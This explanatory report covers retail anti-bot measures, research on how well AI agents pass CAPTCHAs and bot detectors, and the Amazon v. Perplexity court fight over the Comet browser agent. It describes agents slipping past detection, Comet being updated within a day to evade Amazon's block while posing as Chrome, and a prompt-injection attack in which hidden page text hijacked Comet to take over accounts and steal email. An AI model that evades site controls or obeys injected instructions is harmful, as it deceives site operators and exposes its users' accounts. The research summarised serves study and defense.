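Sony started selling some consoles by invitation, and Amazon followed in 2022 (Sims, *Invite-based ordering comes to Amazon, starting with game consoles*). Customers asked for an invitation, and Amazon chose whom to invite. It apparently considered their order history and account age, according to HotHardware's *Amazon Schools Walmart And Best Buy On Handling PS5 Restocks*. In 2023 it also used invitations for some Prime Day discounts, GeekWire reported.

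Nintendo set stricter conditions for the Switch 2 in 2025. In the US and Canada, its own store gave priority to people who had paid for its online service for at least 12 months, played for at least 50 hours and agreed to share their gameplay data, according to Engadget's *Nintendo is prioritizing Switch Online subscribers in its Switch 2 pre-orders*. The deadline for meeting these conditions was April 2, more than a month before the first invitations went out, so a reseller could not qualify by signing up after the sale was announced. To get priority for 600 consoles, a reseller would have needed 600 accounts, each with at least a year of paid membership, and a total of 30,000 hours of play.

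The same conditions shut out many ordinary buyers, according to The Shortcut's *Switch 2 pre-order at My Nintendo Store*. A parent buying a child's first console would have had no playing history, and anyone who chose not to share data lost priority. The British store originally required two years of membership. Once it had more consoles, it stopped requiring invitations but still sold only to paying members, one console each, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Switch 2 pre-orders are now on My Nintendo Store UK*.

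### The Stopping Grinch Bots Act

In 2018, members of Congress introduced a bill to extend the ticket rules to retail, and sponsors have reintroduced it in later Congresses. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced the latest version, the *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2025*, on December 17, 2025. It would extend the BOTS Act's bans to controls that any website uses to enforce posted purchase limits or "to manage inventory", and would keep the same enforcers.

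Like the BOTS Act, the bill mentions bots only in its title, so it could also cover buying by hand. A fact sheet from the Office of Congressman Paul Tonko, *Stopping Grinch Bots* (2025), says the bill bans "knowingly" circumventing controls, but that word does not appear in the ban itself. The bill also does not define managing inventory, so an AI agent that solved a CAPTCHA to buy one pair of shoes could face the same legal risk as one that did so to buy a single ticket.

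Consumer groups such as Consumer Reports support the bill, and Walmart asked lawmakers to act on retail bots in 2020. Even so, PolicySoup's *S. 3516 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed the Senate version in committee in 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

It is unclear why the idea has stalled. Party control may be one reason, since both lead sponsors are Democrats and Republicans controlled Congress in 2025 and 2026. Public interest also tends to peak at Christmas and fade when the shortage ends. Ticket bots have drawn more sustained attention, and a Senate committee had already sent the *Mitigating Automated Internet Networks for Event Ticketing Act* (2025), which would tighten the ticket rules, to the full Senate that September. Brands that can cancel orders and choose their customers may also have felt less need for a new law.

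### Did new ways of selling work better than blocking?

Retailers' counts of blocked attempts don't show who got the goods, and relatively few bots can produce a large count. A bot that tried ten times a second would make 18,000 attempts in half an hour, so about 1,100 bots could account for all of Walmart's 20 million blocked attempts. Nike's claim that it stops up to 12 billion bot calls a month has the same weakness.

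The case for draws and invitations is stronger, because they remove the advantage of speed even when the shop fails to spot a bot. But they work only if it is hard for one buyer to collect many accounts. Adidas sold Yeezys through an online lottery, but Joe Hebert still got 600 pairs of the Zyon, equal to 1.5 percent of a typical release. Nintendo's conditions were much harder to fake, but they put new customers at the greatest disadvantage. A simple draw is easier for buyers, who give a phone number and no longer wait for hours, though most still lose.

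Resale prices probably affected bot users more than either approach. Fernandez reports that Yeezy resale prices dipped in 2018 after Adidas made more pairs. By late 2022 Nike was at times producing more shoes than people wanted, and resellers' margins were shrinking, according to Sole Retriever. Government stimulus checks, which had helped some people start botting, had also ended. The Business of Fashion reported that the resale value of popular shoes fell further around 2023.

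A small drop in resale prices is enough to make a bot unprofitable. If the Zyon had resold for about a tenth less, Hebert would have made nothing on his 600 pairs. Brands can lower resale prices by making more shoes, but they have been reluctant to make too many because scarcity is a large part of the shoes' appeal.

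## How do platforms detect bots, and can they detect AI agents?

Falling resale prices stop bots without any need for detection, but shops cannot count on that, so they run several checks on each visitor. In experiments, researchers can tell today's AI agents from people quite reliably, but the detectors that sites use miss many agents. Agents that run in a customer's own browser are the hardest to catch.

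### The checks, in the order a visitor meets them

A rate limit caps the number of requests one network address or account can make in a given time. It takes few resources to run and stops crude bots, but it can also lock out people who share an address, such as students on a campus network. Bot operators respond by spreading their requests over more addresses, as Bidder's Edge did in 1999, or by slowing down. Slowing down can make a sneaker bot miss shoes that sell out in a minute, but it makes little difference to an AI agent buying one kettle.

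The site can also look up the reputation of the visitor's IP address. Data-center addresses are cheap to rent but look suspicious, so some bot operators pay more to send their traffic through home internet connections. This check can wrongly block people who use a privacy service or whose address was previously used by a bot. It also lets some obvious bots through. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested simple download scripts against Cloudflare's free bot blocking. The scripts identified themselves as automated but still got in, apparently because they came from a university network.

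Platforms next check the visitor's fingerprint, a set of technical details that together point to a particular kind of software. The first message of a secure connection shows which encryption methods the visitor's program supports. Once the page loads, a script can read more details. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) lists browser version, operating system, screen resolution and installed fonts as typical ones. To look ordinary, an operator has to run a full browser instead of a light script, which takes more computing power. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" modes meant to disguise AI agents sometimes made them easier to spot, partly because the altered details contradicted one another.

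Fingerprinting also catches harmless software. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browser setups of the kind privacy researchers use. About 15 percent of the sites blocked the browser running without a visible window, and about 7 percent blocked each of the others.

A site can record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. People pause unevenly between keys and move the pointer along curves, while software often pastes text and jumps straight to a button. The site may mistake people for bots if they navigate by keyboard or use a password manager that fills in a form all at once. An operator can program a bot to imitate human movement, but that takes development work and slows the bot down. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a newer product, Precursor, that monitors behavior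 continuously.

If a visitor still looks suspicious, the site may show a CAPTCHA. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic, in that the task should take little effort for a person and a lot for software. It now takes little effort for either. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services, which charge between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 solutions. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2, Google's puzzle-based check, in every one of 100 attempts.

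Puzzles also shut out some people with poor eyesight and irritate many others. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, replies that puzzles still slow attacks and make them more expensive. Ousat and colleagues' results give some support to this claim for hCaptcha's harder puzzles. Only two of the seven services offered to solve them, and one of those two succeeded just 58 percent of the time.

Many sites now score visitors silently instead of showing them a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of four major bot-checking services on the home pages of 35,786 popular sites. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which works this way. The CAPTCHA-solving services got an acceptable score only 23 percent of the time on average.

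Such scores can depend heavily on account history. Two AI agents failed all 20 attempts at reCAPTCHA v3 with a new Google account, but passed at least 18 of 20 with an established account that had a history of ordinary use. A shop can also check customers' history in its own records, as Nintendo did with the Switch 2, though this again puts the burden on new customers. Bot operators have to buy established accounts or wait months for new ones to age. An AI agent that works in its user's browser has the user's history from the start.

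The last check is proof of identity or payment, such as a verified phone number, a card in the buyer's name or a photo of a passport. It is intrusive and excludes people who lack the right documents. It is probably also the most expensive check to get around at scale, although Key Investment Group allegedly did so with racks of SIM cards and thousands of card numbers. *Problems*, an unsigned web page about ways to prove that a user is human, argues that phone numbers are not scarce and that AI can now pass checks that compare an ID with a selfie. An agent making a legitimate purchase can pass a payment check by using its customer's own card.

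### When is a bot worth running?

Each check either raises the cost of an attempt or lowers its chance of success. A bot is worth running as long as:

chance of success × profit from a success > cost of an attempt

Joe Hebert made $33 a pair on his Yeezys. If a sneaker bot made the same amount, and one in 100 attempts succeeded at a cost of 5 cents per attempt, it would spend an average of $5 on attempts for each pair.

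Someone who uses an AI agent to buy a kettle makes no profit but saves ten minutes, worth $5 if they value their time at $30 an hour. I assume the agent succeeds nine times in ten and costs 30 cents to run. All these inputs except Hebert's $33 are illustrative.

| | Sneaker bot | AI agent buying a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a success | $33.00 | $5.00 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 90% |
| Expected gain per attempt | $0.33 | $4.50 |
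| Cost per attempt | $0.05 | $0.30 |
| Left over | $0.28 | $4.20 |
| Left over if a new check adds $0.50 per attempt | −$0.22 | $3.70 |

The extra 50 cents makes the sneaker bot unprofitable because the bot needs about 100 attempts to get one pair. Each cent added to an attempt adds about a dollar to the cost of the shoes, but just over a cent to the cost of the agent's kettle.

A puzzle adds far less than 50 cents to the cost of an attempt. At half a cent per solution, the highest price that solving services charge, the sneaker bot would still come out 27.5 cents ahead each time. The same puzzle takes five seconds of a shopper's time, which is worth about 4 cents at $30 an hour, or eight times what the bot pays. Requiring a new verified account for every attempt would probably reduce the bot's profit far more than any puzzle.

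A shop can also lower the chance of success by blocking attempts. If it blocks nine in ten, the sneaker bot's expected gain drops to 3.3 cents, less than the 5 cents it spends. The agent's expected gain drops to 45 cents, so by the formula it should keep trying, but its user will probably give up and buy the kettle by hand or from another shop. The block therefore deters the reseller, but its main effect on the ordinary customer is annoyance, and the shop may lose a sale.

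A reseller who used an AI agent to try to buy scarce shoes would face the same economics as one who used a sneaker bot, but with higher running costs. Fayolle and colleagues note that agents are more expensive than older bots because they need an advanced model and a full browser, but they expect the cost gap to narrow.

### Why AI agents are harder to sort

Bot detectors usually treat software and customers as separate groups, but an AI agent may be placing an order that a real customer requested and will pay for.

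Some agents, such as Claude for Chrome, run in the user's own browser and use its network address, cookies and logins. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that three such agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source project Browser Use, had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. All three used browsers built on the same software as Google Chrome.

Other agents run on the developer's servers, where every copy tends to look alike. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT's agent always reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores, and its IP address usually belonged to a data center. But two other server-based agents, Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, each used home internet connections on more than 30 networks.

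Shops may still welcome agents that are easy to detect. A shop that knows only that software is making a purchase can't tell whether it is buying for one household or for a reseller. Akamai, which sells bot detection, sorts bots into "verified" ones that identify themselves and "unverified" ones. Some agents now sign their requests so that sites can recognize them, but an agent that doesn't may still be working for an ordinary customer.

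Undetected agents also distort the figures for bot traffic, because an agent that passes for a person is presumably counted as human. According to Fortune (2026), Cloudflare measured bots at 57.5 percent of web page requests in June 2026, while the French security company Thales put bot traffic at 53 percent in 2026. Both figures are partial, since no company sees the whole web.

### Can AI agents pass CAPTCHAs?

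In May 2025, AI models were still poor at the newer kinds of puzzle. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reports that people solved 93.3 percent of its puzzles and that every model solved far fewer.

About a year later, the best model did nearly as well on a different set of CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds, including distorted text, sliders and jigsaws. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8 percent and GPT-5.4 70 percent.

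The models did much worse when Song and colleagues also checked how they had reached the answer, for example whether they had dragged the slider into place. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 to 23.8 percent. Gemini did best, at 45 percent. The researchers wrote the rules for this check themselves, so a commercial system might be easier or harder to satisfy. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing 97 people with 150 runs by three AI models on 30 tasks, mostly from psychology.

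The newest models do better on harder puzzles. In November 2026, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues) presented 125 puzzles that require thinking in three dimensions, such as moving a sofa around a corner, and tested three versions of each.

| | Average success | Puzzles solved in all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
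| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32.0% | 7.2% |

People still solve these puzzles more reliably than GPT-6 Astra, but the gap is too small for a shop to rely on at checkout. A shop that showed each visitor one puzzle would turn away about 1 person in 17 and admit nearly three-quarters of Astra's attempts. Requiring all three versions would still admit more than half of Astra's attempts, while turning away about 15 percent of people and taking each visitor around 100 seconds. The gap may not last. When Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 solved examples, its success rate rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent.

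Agents also have to get past defenses other than puzzles. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested six AI agents on nine protected sites they had set up. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through every defense with at least one of the AI models they ran on. ChatGPT's agent solved the CAPTCHA but got stuck on Turnstile, a Cloudflare check that inspects the browser and usually shows no puzzle.

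Some agents refuse to attempt a task, so a low pass rate can reflect the developer's policy instead of the agent's ability. When Ousat and colleagues asked Perplexity's Comet to log in to their test sites, it declined every time, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.

### How well can sites tell agents from people?

Fayolle and colleagues could identify even the agents that had passed every defense. They trained a classifier on data from their test sites to tell whether each visit came from a person, an older automation tool or a particular AI agent. They used 1,370 of their initial 1,449 visits.

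| Information used | Share of visits labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 60% |
| First message of the secure connection | 45% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All of the above | 99% |

The classifier had to identify the exact tool, which is harder than telling software from people. But the human visits all came from the researchers' two laptops, so the results are little help in estimating how often such a classifier would mistake a customer with an unusual computer for an agent.

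Wang and colleagues used a wider range of people. They had 56 students and seven AI agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, and the students made 546 in total. The researchers scored their classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. A classifier using typing, scrolling and pointer movement scored 0.999. One using only browser fingerprints scored 0.82, mainly because it confused some agents with one another.

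The classifier scored lower on tasks it had not been trained on. Using behavior alone, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, though adding browser fingerprints kept the score above 0.93. Detection from behavior alone was also slow. The classifier needed about three minutes of behavior to reach its best accuracy, and most agents finished their tasks in that time. An agent could therefore have paid and left before a detector that relied on behavior could reliably identify it. With fingerprints added, the classifier needed only about a minute.

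AI agents are hard to detect partly because many detectors have only two labels, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three labeled 30 to 39 percent of the sessions as human. The fourth caught every session, but the researchers think this was a coincidence. When they added a third label for AI agents, the classifiers they tested caught every session.

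That perfect score probably overstates how well the method works. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and searched the web, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. All the agent sessions also used the same automation tool, and Choudhary and colleagues found that the telltale signs came from how this tool produces clicks and movements, not from how the AI model reasons. Agents that control the browser differently may not leave the same signs.

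Detectors already in use did worse. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls stopped only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five commercial detectors on 150 automated sessions each. The detectors caught between 33 and 87 percent of their sessions. Roundtable sells the detector that caught the most, and only a third of the sessions involved AI agents. The company did not measure how often the detectors flagged real people.

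### How many customers would a detector flag by mistake?

Mistaking people for AI agents matters because agents are still rare. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports data from the company HUMAN Security showing that agents carrying out browser tasks made up 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in 2025. Most of the rest came from crawlers collecting training data.

Suppose one visit in 1,000 to a shop comes from an AI agent, and a detector catches 99 percent of agents but also flags 1 percent of people. In 100,000 visits, it would flag 99 agents and 999 people, so about ten of every eleven flagged visitors would be human.

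The bot-detection company DataDome says it challenges fewer than one person in 10,000, according to AIMultiple. At that rate, the detector in the example would flag at most ten people. But when AIMultiple tested 92 sites that used DataDome, it found a block rate of only 16 percent, so the product may wrongly challenge few people partly because it lets a lot of traffic through.

The academic studies are too small to show whether a detector could be that accurate. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes in its final test, but the test included only about 110 human visits. A detector that wrongly flags nearly 3 percent of people could, by luck, classify that many visits without an error.

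How readily a shop can accept blocking real customers by mistake depends on what it is selling. In a limited shoe release, every pair sells even if the detector turns away some real fans, but a shop that wrongly blocks someone who wants a kettle may lose the sale.

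## What have courts decided about AI shopping agents?

A retailer that can't reliably detect an AI agent can still ask a court to block it. Amazon did this with Perplexity's Comet browser, and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Amazon can still pursue its other claims, and the ruling may not protect agents that run on their developers' servers.

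### From the first warning to the injunction

Amazon and Perplexity had been arguing for a year before they went to court. In November 2024, Amazon objected to Perplexity placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran itself. According to Kaba, Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store unless the two companies could agree on terms. They still had no agreement on terms when Amazon noticed Comet's agent operating in the store in early August 2025.

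Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent in its Comet browser identify itself. Browsers usually identify themselves to each site with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to change this, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. Press Gazette reports that Amazon says it told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that their agents were not allowed to shop covertly.

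Kaba's letter of October 31 gave Perplexity until Monday, November 3, to comply. Amazon sued on November 4, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. Amazon relied on the CFAA and California's computer-crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. She found that Amazon had probably not authorized Comet's access, and that the customers' permission did not change this, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). McCarthy recalls calling her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to agents in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The injunction never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold while Perplexity appealed (Ballard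 Spahr, 2026).

The result was hard to predict from the June 11 hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) described the three judges as skeptical of Perplexity, though they struggled with both sides' arguments. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) noted that one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under such an old law.

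### Whose computer contacts Amazon?

The decision of August 4 depends on the path that data takes when Comet shops. Comet has three parts, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity. An ordinary browser and an AI feature called the Assistant both run on the customer's computer. The AI model runs on Perplexity's servers. An errand goes roughly like this:

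1. The customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's servers send it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the customer's request.
4. The model works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as clicking on a product.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends another request to Amazon.

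The last three steps repeat until the task is done. The customer must also manually approve a purchase before it is made, according to Perplexity's appeal brief, as described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, started from Van Buren, in which the Supreme Court defined "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization. Smith took "whoever" to mean a person, so the Assistant, as a tool, could not be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but in the court's view that does not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The customer was the only remaining candidate.

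Amazon had argued that Perplexity was doing far more than supplying a tool. Its lawyer told the judges that "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops", according to a transcript quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork. That is true of Comet, but the blog's author, a former Mozilla engineer, thinks this was a commercial choice. Perplexity could ship a weaker model that ran entirely on the customer's machine, and Amazon would probably object just as much.

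The same blog post gives a reason to doubt the court's test. A browser maker could send commands that the customer never asked for, and the requests would still come from the customer's computer. It would be strange to hold that only the customer was accessing the site. The court left room for such cases, and Cooley notes that a developer with more control over its agent, or one whose servers contact the site directly, might still be liable.

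### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

The main precedent against Perplexity was Facebook v. Power Ventures, which let a platform block a company even though users had given it permission, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Amazon had refused Perplexity access much as Facebook had refused Power. Kaba also quoted the court's warning in that case that "technological gamesmanship" would not excuse a company whose permission had been revoked.

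According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the judges answered that the earlier opinion was mostly about authorization and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power accessed Facebook. They also noted that Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's computer.

BrandTotal's browser extension was closer to Comet. A trial judge found in 2022 that one version collected only data that Facebook had already sent to the user, and did not itself communicate with Facebook's servers. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Comet's Assistant does more, since it clicks and shops instead of just collecting data.

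| Software | What it did | What contacted the platform | Result of the hacking claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures (2016) | Caused messages to appear on Facebook | Power's own systems | Power lost |
| BrandTotal's extension (2022) | Collected data already sent to the user | The user's browser | Judge found no access to Facebook's servers |
| Comet (2026) | Browsed Amazon and placed orders | The user's browser, on Perplexity's instructions | Amazon unlikely to succeed |

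The court has not overruled Power Ventures or decided whether a customer's permission can outweigh Amazon's refusal. Because the judges concluded that Perplexity was not accessing Amazon, they did not need to ask whether it had authorization.

### Criminal law and weak evidence of harm

The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so the court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a truly ambiguous criminal statute against liability. If Perplexity was violating the CFAA by accessing Amazon's computers, its customers might also be committing a crime by helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

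Even if customers are the ones who access Amazon when they use Comet, a CFAA claim against an ordinary user would probably fail, at least while the user's account remained open. Amazon gave customers their accounts, and since Van Buren, breaking a rule about how to use a system has been poor evidence of hacking if the person was allowed to enter it.

The same reasoning may also help Perplexity against a claim that it induced its customers to break the law. The judge in Ryanair v. Booking.com accepted that a company can violate the CFAA by inducing someone else's unauthorized access. But Booking.com's vendor was an outsider acting after Ryanair had objected, whereas a Comet user is Amazon's own customer.

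The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, but this part of the opinion looks less secure. California's statute also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed without permission, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers choose what the Assistant clicks, but the judges said the customer still caused the access. California's courts could read the statute differently.

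Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm money could not repair, and it argued that Comet made shopping worse. The judges found this abstract, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), because customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant if it shopped badly. Southwest's similar argument succeeded against Kiwi, but Kiwi was reselling tickets, and its passengers might well have blamed the airline.

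The court added that a ban would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology without good reason, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

### Amazon's case for control

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity lacked its consent. Customer accounts sit on Amazon's computers, and Amazon repeatedly told Perplexity not to enter them. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, supported Amazon, arguing that users cannot "pass along" their right to enter password-protected areas when the site's owner has forbidden the third party to do so. Publishers have their own interest in this because many keep articles behind a login.

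Amazon also wanted agents to identify themselves, because it cannot set rules for an agent, or trace problems to it, if the agent looks like a person using Chrome. Digital Content Next, another publishers' group, pointed out that Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, identifies itself and obeys websites' crawling instructions (PPC Land, *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*). However, Buy for Me's task is easier than Comet's because it doesn't use customers' logins.

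Perplexity had an ordinary reason to copy Chrome's user-agent string. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave, which are also built on Chrome's open-source code, do much the same because sites often disable features for browsers they don't recognize. But that does not explain why Perplexity released a new version within a day of Amazon's block. Comet could presumably also use Chrome's string while the customer browses and announce the Assistant only when it takes over. Perplexity would probably object that Amazon would use the announcement to block the Assistant, so the dispute over disclosure is also about Amazon's consent.

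The security argument concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or image and the AI model follows them. The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page, instructions hidden in the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and steal email from Gmail. On Amazon, an attacker might place orders or post fake reviews in a customer's name.

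Comet also sends Perplexity screenshots. EFF stresses that the customer's password stays on the customer's computer, but accepts that Comet can access private information, such as past purchases, when the browser displays it.

These risks are real, but they do not clearly set Comet apart from ordinary browsers, which also have serious security flaws, according to Educated Guesswork. Educated Guesswork also expresses doubt that security alone explains Amazon's lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon had offered limited evidence of the danger. Amazon could make a stronger case if attackers used Comet against a significant number of its customers.

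### The case for letting users choose

Perplexity's supporters argue that a customer who may open an account may also choose the software that opens it. In a joint brief, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, wrote that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes" (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)). They cited Power Ventures for this, although Power lost once Facebook had told it to stop.

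The supporters were most concerned about criminal liability. EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organizations warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let a website outlaw any tool it disliked, including password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. They noted that in 2020 Facebook invoked anti-hacking laws to threaten the small company behind the Friendly browser because its software changed how Facebook looked.

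The ACLU and the Knight Institute were worried that research could suffer. When New York University researchers gave volunteers a browser extension to record the political ads Facebook showed them, the company threatened legal action. The two groups also cited a survey of 167 researchers in which respondents reported that more than 100 studies of X, formerly Twitter, had been canceled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X. An agent like Comet could help with such research because it can access the pages a logged-in person sees.

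EFF also raised competition, arguing that agents can check many shops quickly, so customers may rely less on Amazon. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica used automated software to study Amazon's price rankings, which shoppers can't easily check by hand, and found that the rankings hid the best deals from many customers.

Perplexity's supporters had a weaker argument when they relied on hiQ v. LinkedIn, the case about scraping public profiles. EFF was right that anyone can open most of Amazon's product pages without an account, and that logging in does not make those pages private. But the injunction concerned password-protected areas, which customers generally have to enter to manage an account or place an order.

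### Claims that Amazon can still bring

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin reports that the complaint draws on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerned the route the data took, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the appeals court relied on the premise that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon.

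The August opinion did not rule out a contract claim by Amazon. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users".

But those terms bind Amazon's users, and Amazon wants to stop Perplexity. Amazon's rules on agents apply to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", as quoted in IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. According to Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to its Conditions of Use. Amazon could suspend customers who use Comet, but that would punish people who were trying to buy from it.

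Amazon may have another way to bind Perplexity, which ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and presumably accepted Amazon's conditions when it opened them. Amazon would have to show that those conditions covered what Comet did later. Southwest had an easier case against Kiwi because Kiwi bought the tickets itself.

Wilson Sonsini lists three other kinds of claim that the court did not decide:

- **Tortious interference** means wrongfully disrupting someone else's contract or business relationship. Amazon could argue that Perplexity knew about the ban on undisclosed agents and released a browser whose normal use breaks it. It would still have to prove harm, which is awkward when the agent is buying things from Amazon.
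- **Trespass to chattels** is probably a weak claim after Intel v. Hamidi, unless Amazon can show that agents impair its servers.
- **Anti-circumvention** claims arise under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting past technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The new version of Comet that beat Amazon's block would be useful evidence. Perplexity could answer that Amazon shows the same product photos to anyone with an ordinary browser, so the block was protecting Amazon's control over software and not its copyrights.

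### Does the old ticket-bot case point the other way?

Ticketmaster won its case against RMG in 2007 even though RMG's customers ran the ticket-buying software. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether the Perplexity ruling means Ticketmaster should have been able to sue only the brokers who ran the software, or whether the RMG case suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other legal theory.

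The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Ticketmaster won its preliminary injunction mainly on contract and copyright claims, and the Ninth Circuit decided neither in Amazon's case. The facts may also differ. Goldman understands that RMG relayed its customers' ticket requests through internet addresses associated with RMG. If so, RMG's systems may have been in direct contact with Ticketmaster's, as Power's were with Facebook's, and RMG might count as accessing the site even under the new test.

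Perplexity should worry about the finding that RMG had probably broken Ticketmaster's terms by using the site while building its tool. Perplexity's engineers may well have tested Comet on Amazon, and Perplexity's servers receive images of Amazon's pages while Comet works. Amazon would still need to prove that Perplexity had agreed to Amazon's terms. The Ticketmaster decision is also a trial judge's preliminary ruling from 2007, so it does not bind other courts.

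Goldman mentions another case that favors Perplexity, Cablevision, in which a company stored customers' television recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Comet's customers also start the process, but they leave many of the later choices to the model. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each developer does and to reach inconsistent results, with high legal costs for the companies.

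### Other suits over software that acts for users

Google and Reddit are suing SerpApi, a company that collects search results for its customers, allegedly including Perplexity. Educated Guesswork reports that Google and Reddit accuse SerpApi in their complaints of helping customers get past blocks by using false user-agent strings and changing internet addresses. These suits concern large-scale data collection, so they have more in common with the fare-scraping cases than with an agent that makes a single purchase. They could still show how courts treat a company that disguises automated requests.

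In Germany, the publisher Axel Springer has sued Eyeo over ad-blocking software. The case raises a similar issue about whether a site can control the software its visitors use, although it does not involve an AI agent. Axel Springer relies on copyright instead of its terms of use.

### Muse and agents that run in the cloud

Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, without waiting for another ruling. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, first reported the block on September 20. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon began showing a pop-up to customers who sent Muse to shop there, calling Muse an unauthorized agent and saying that its continued access violated Amazon's conditions.

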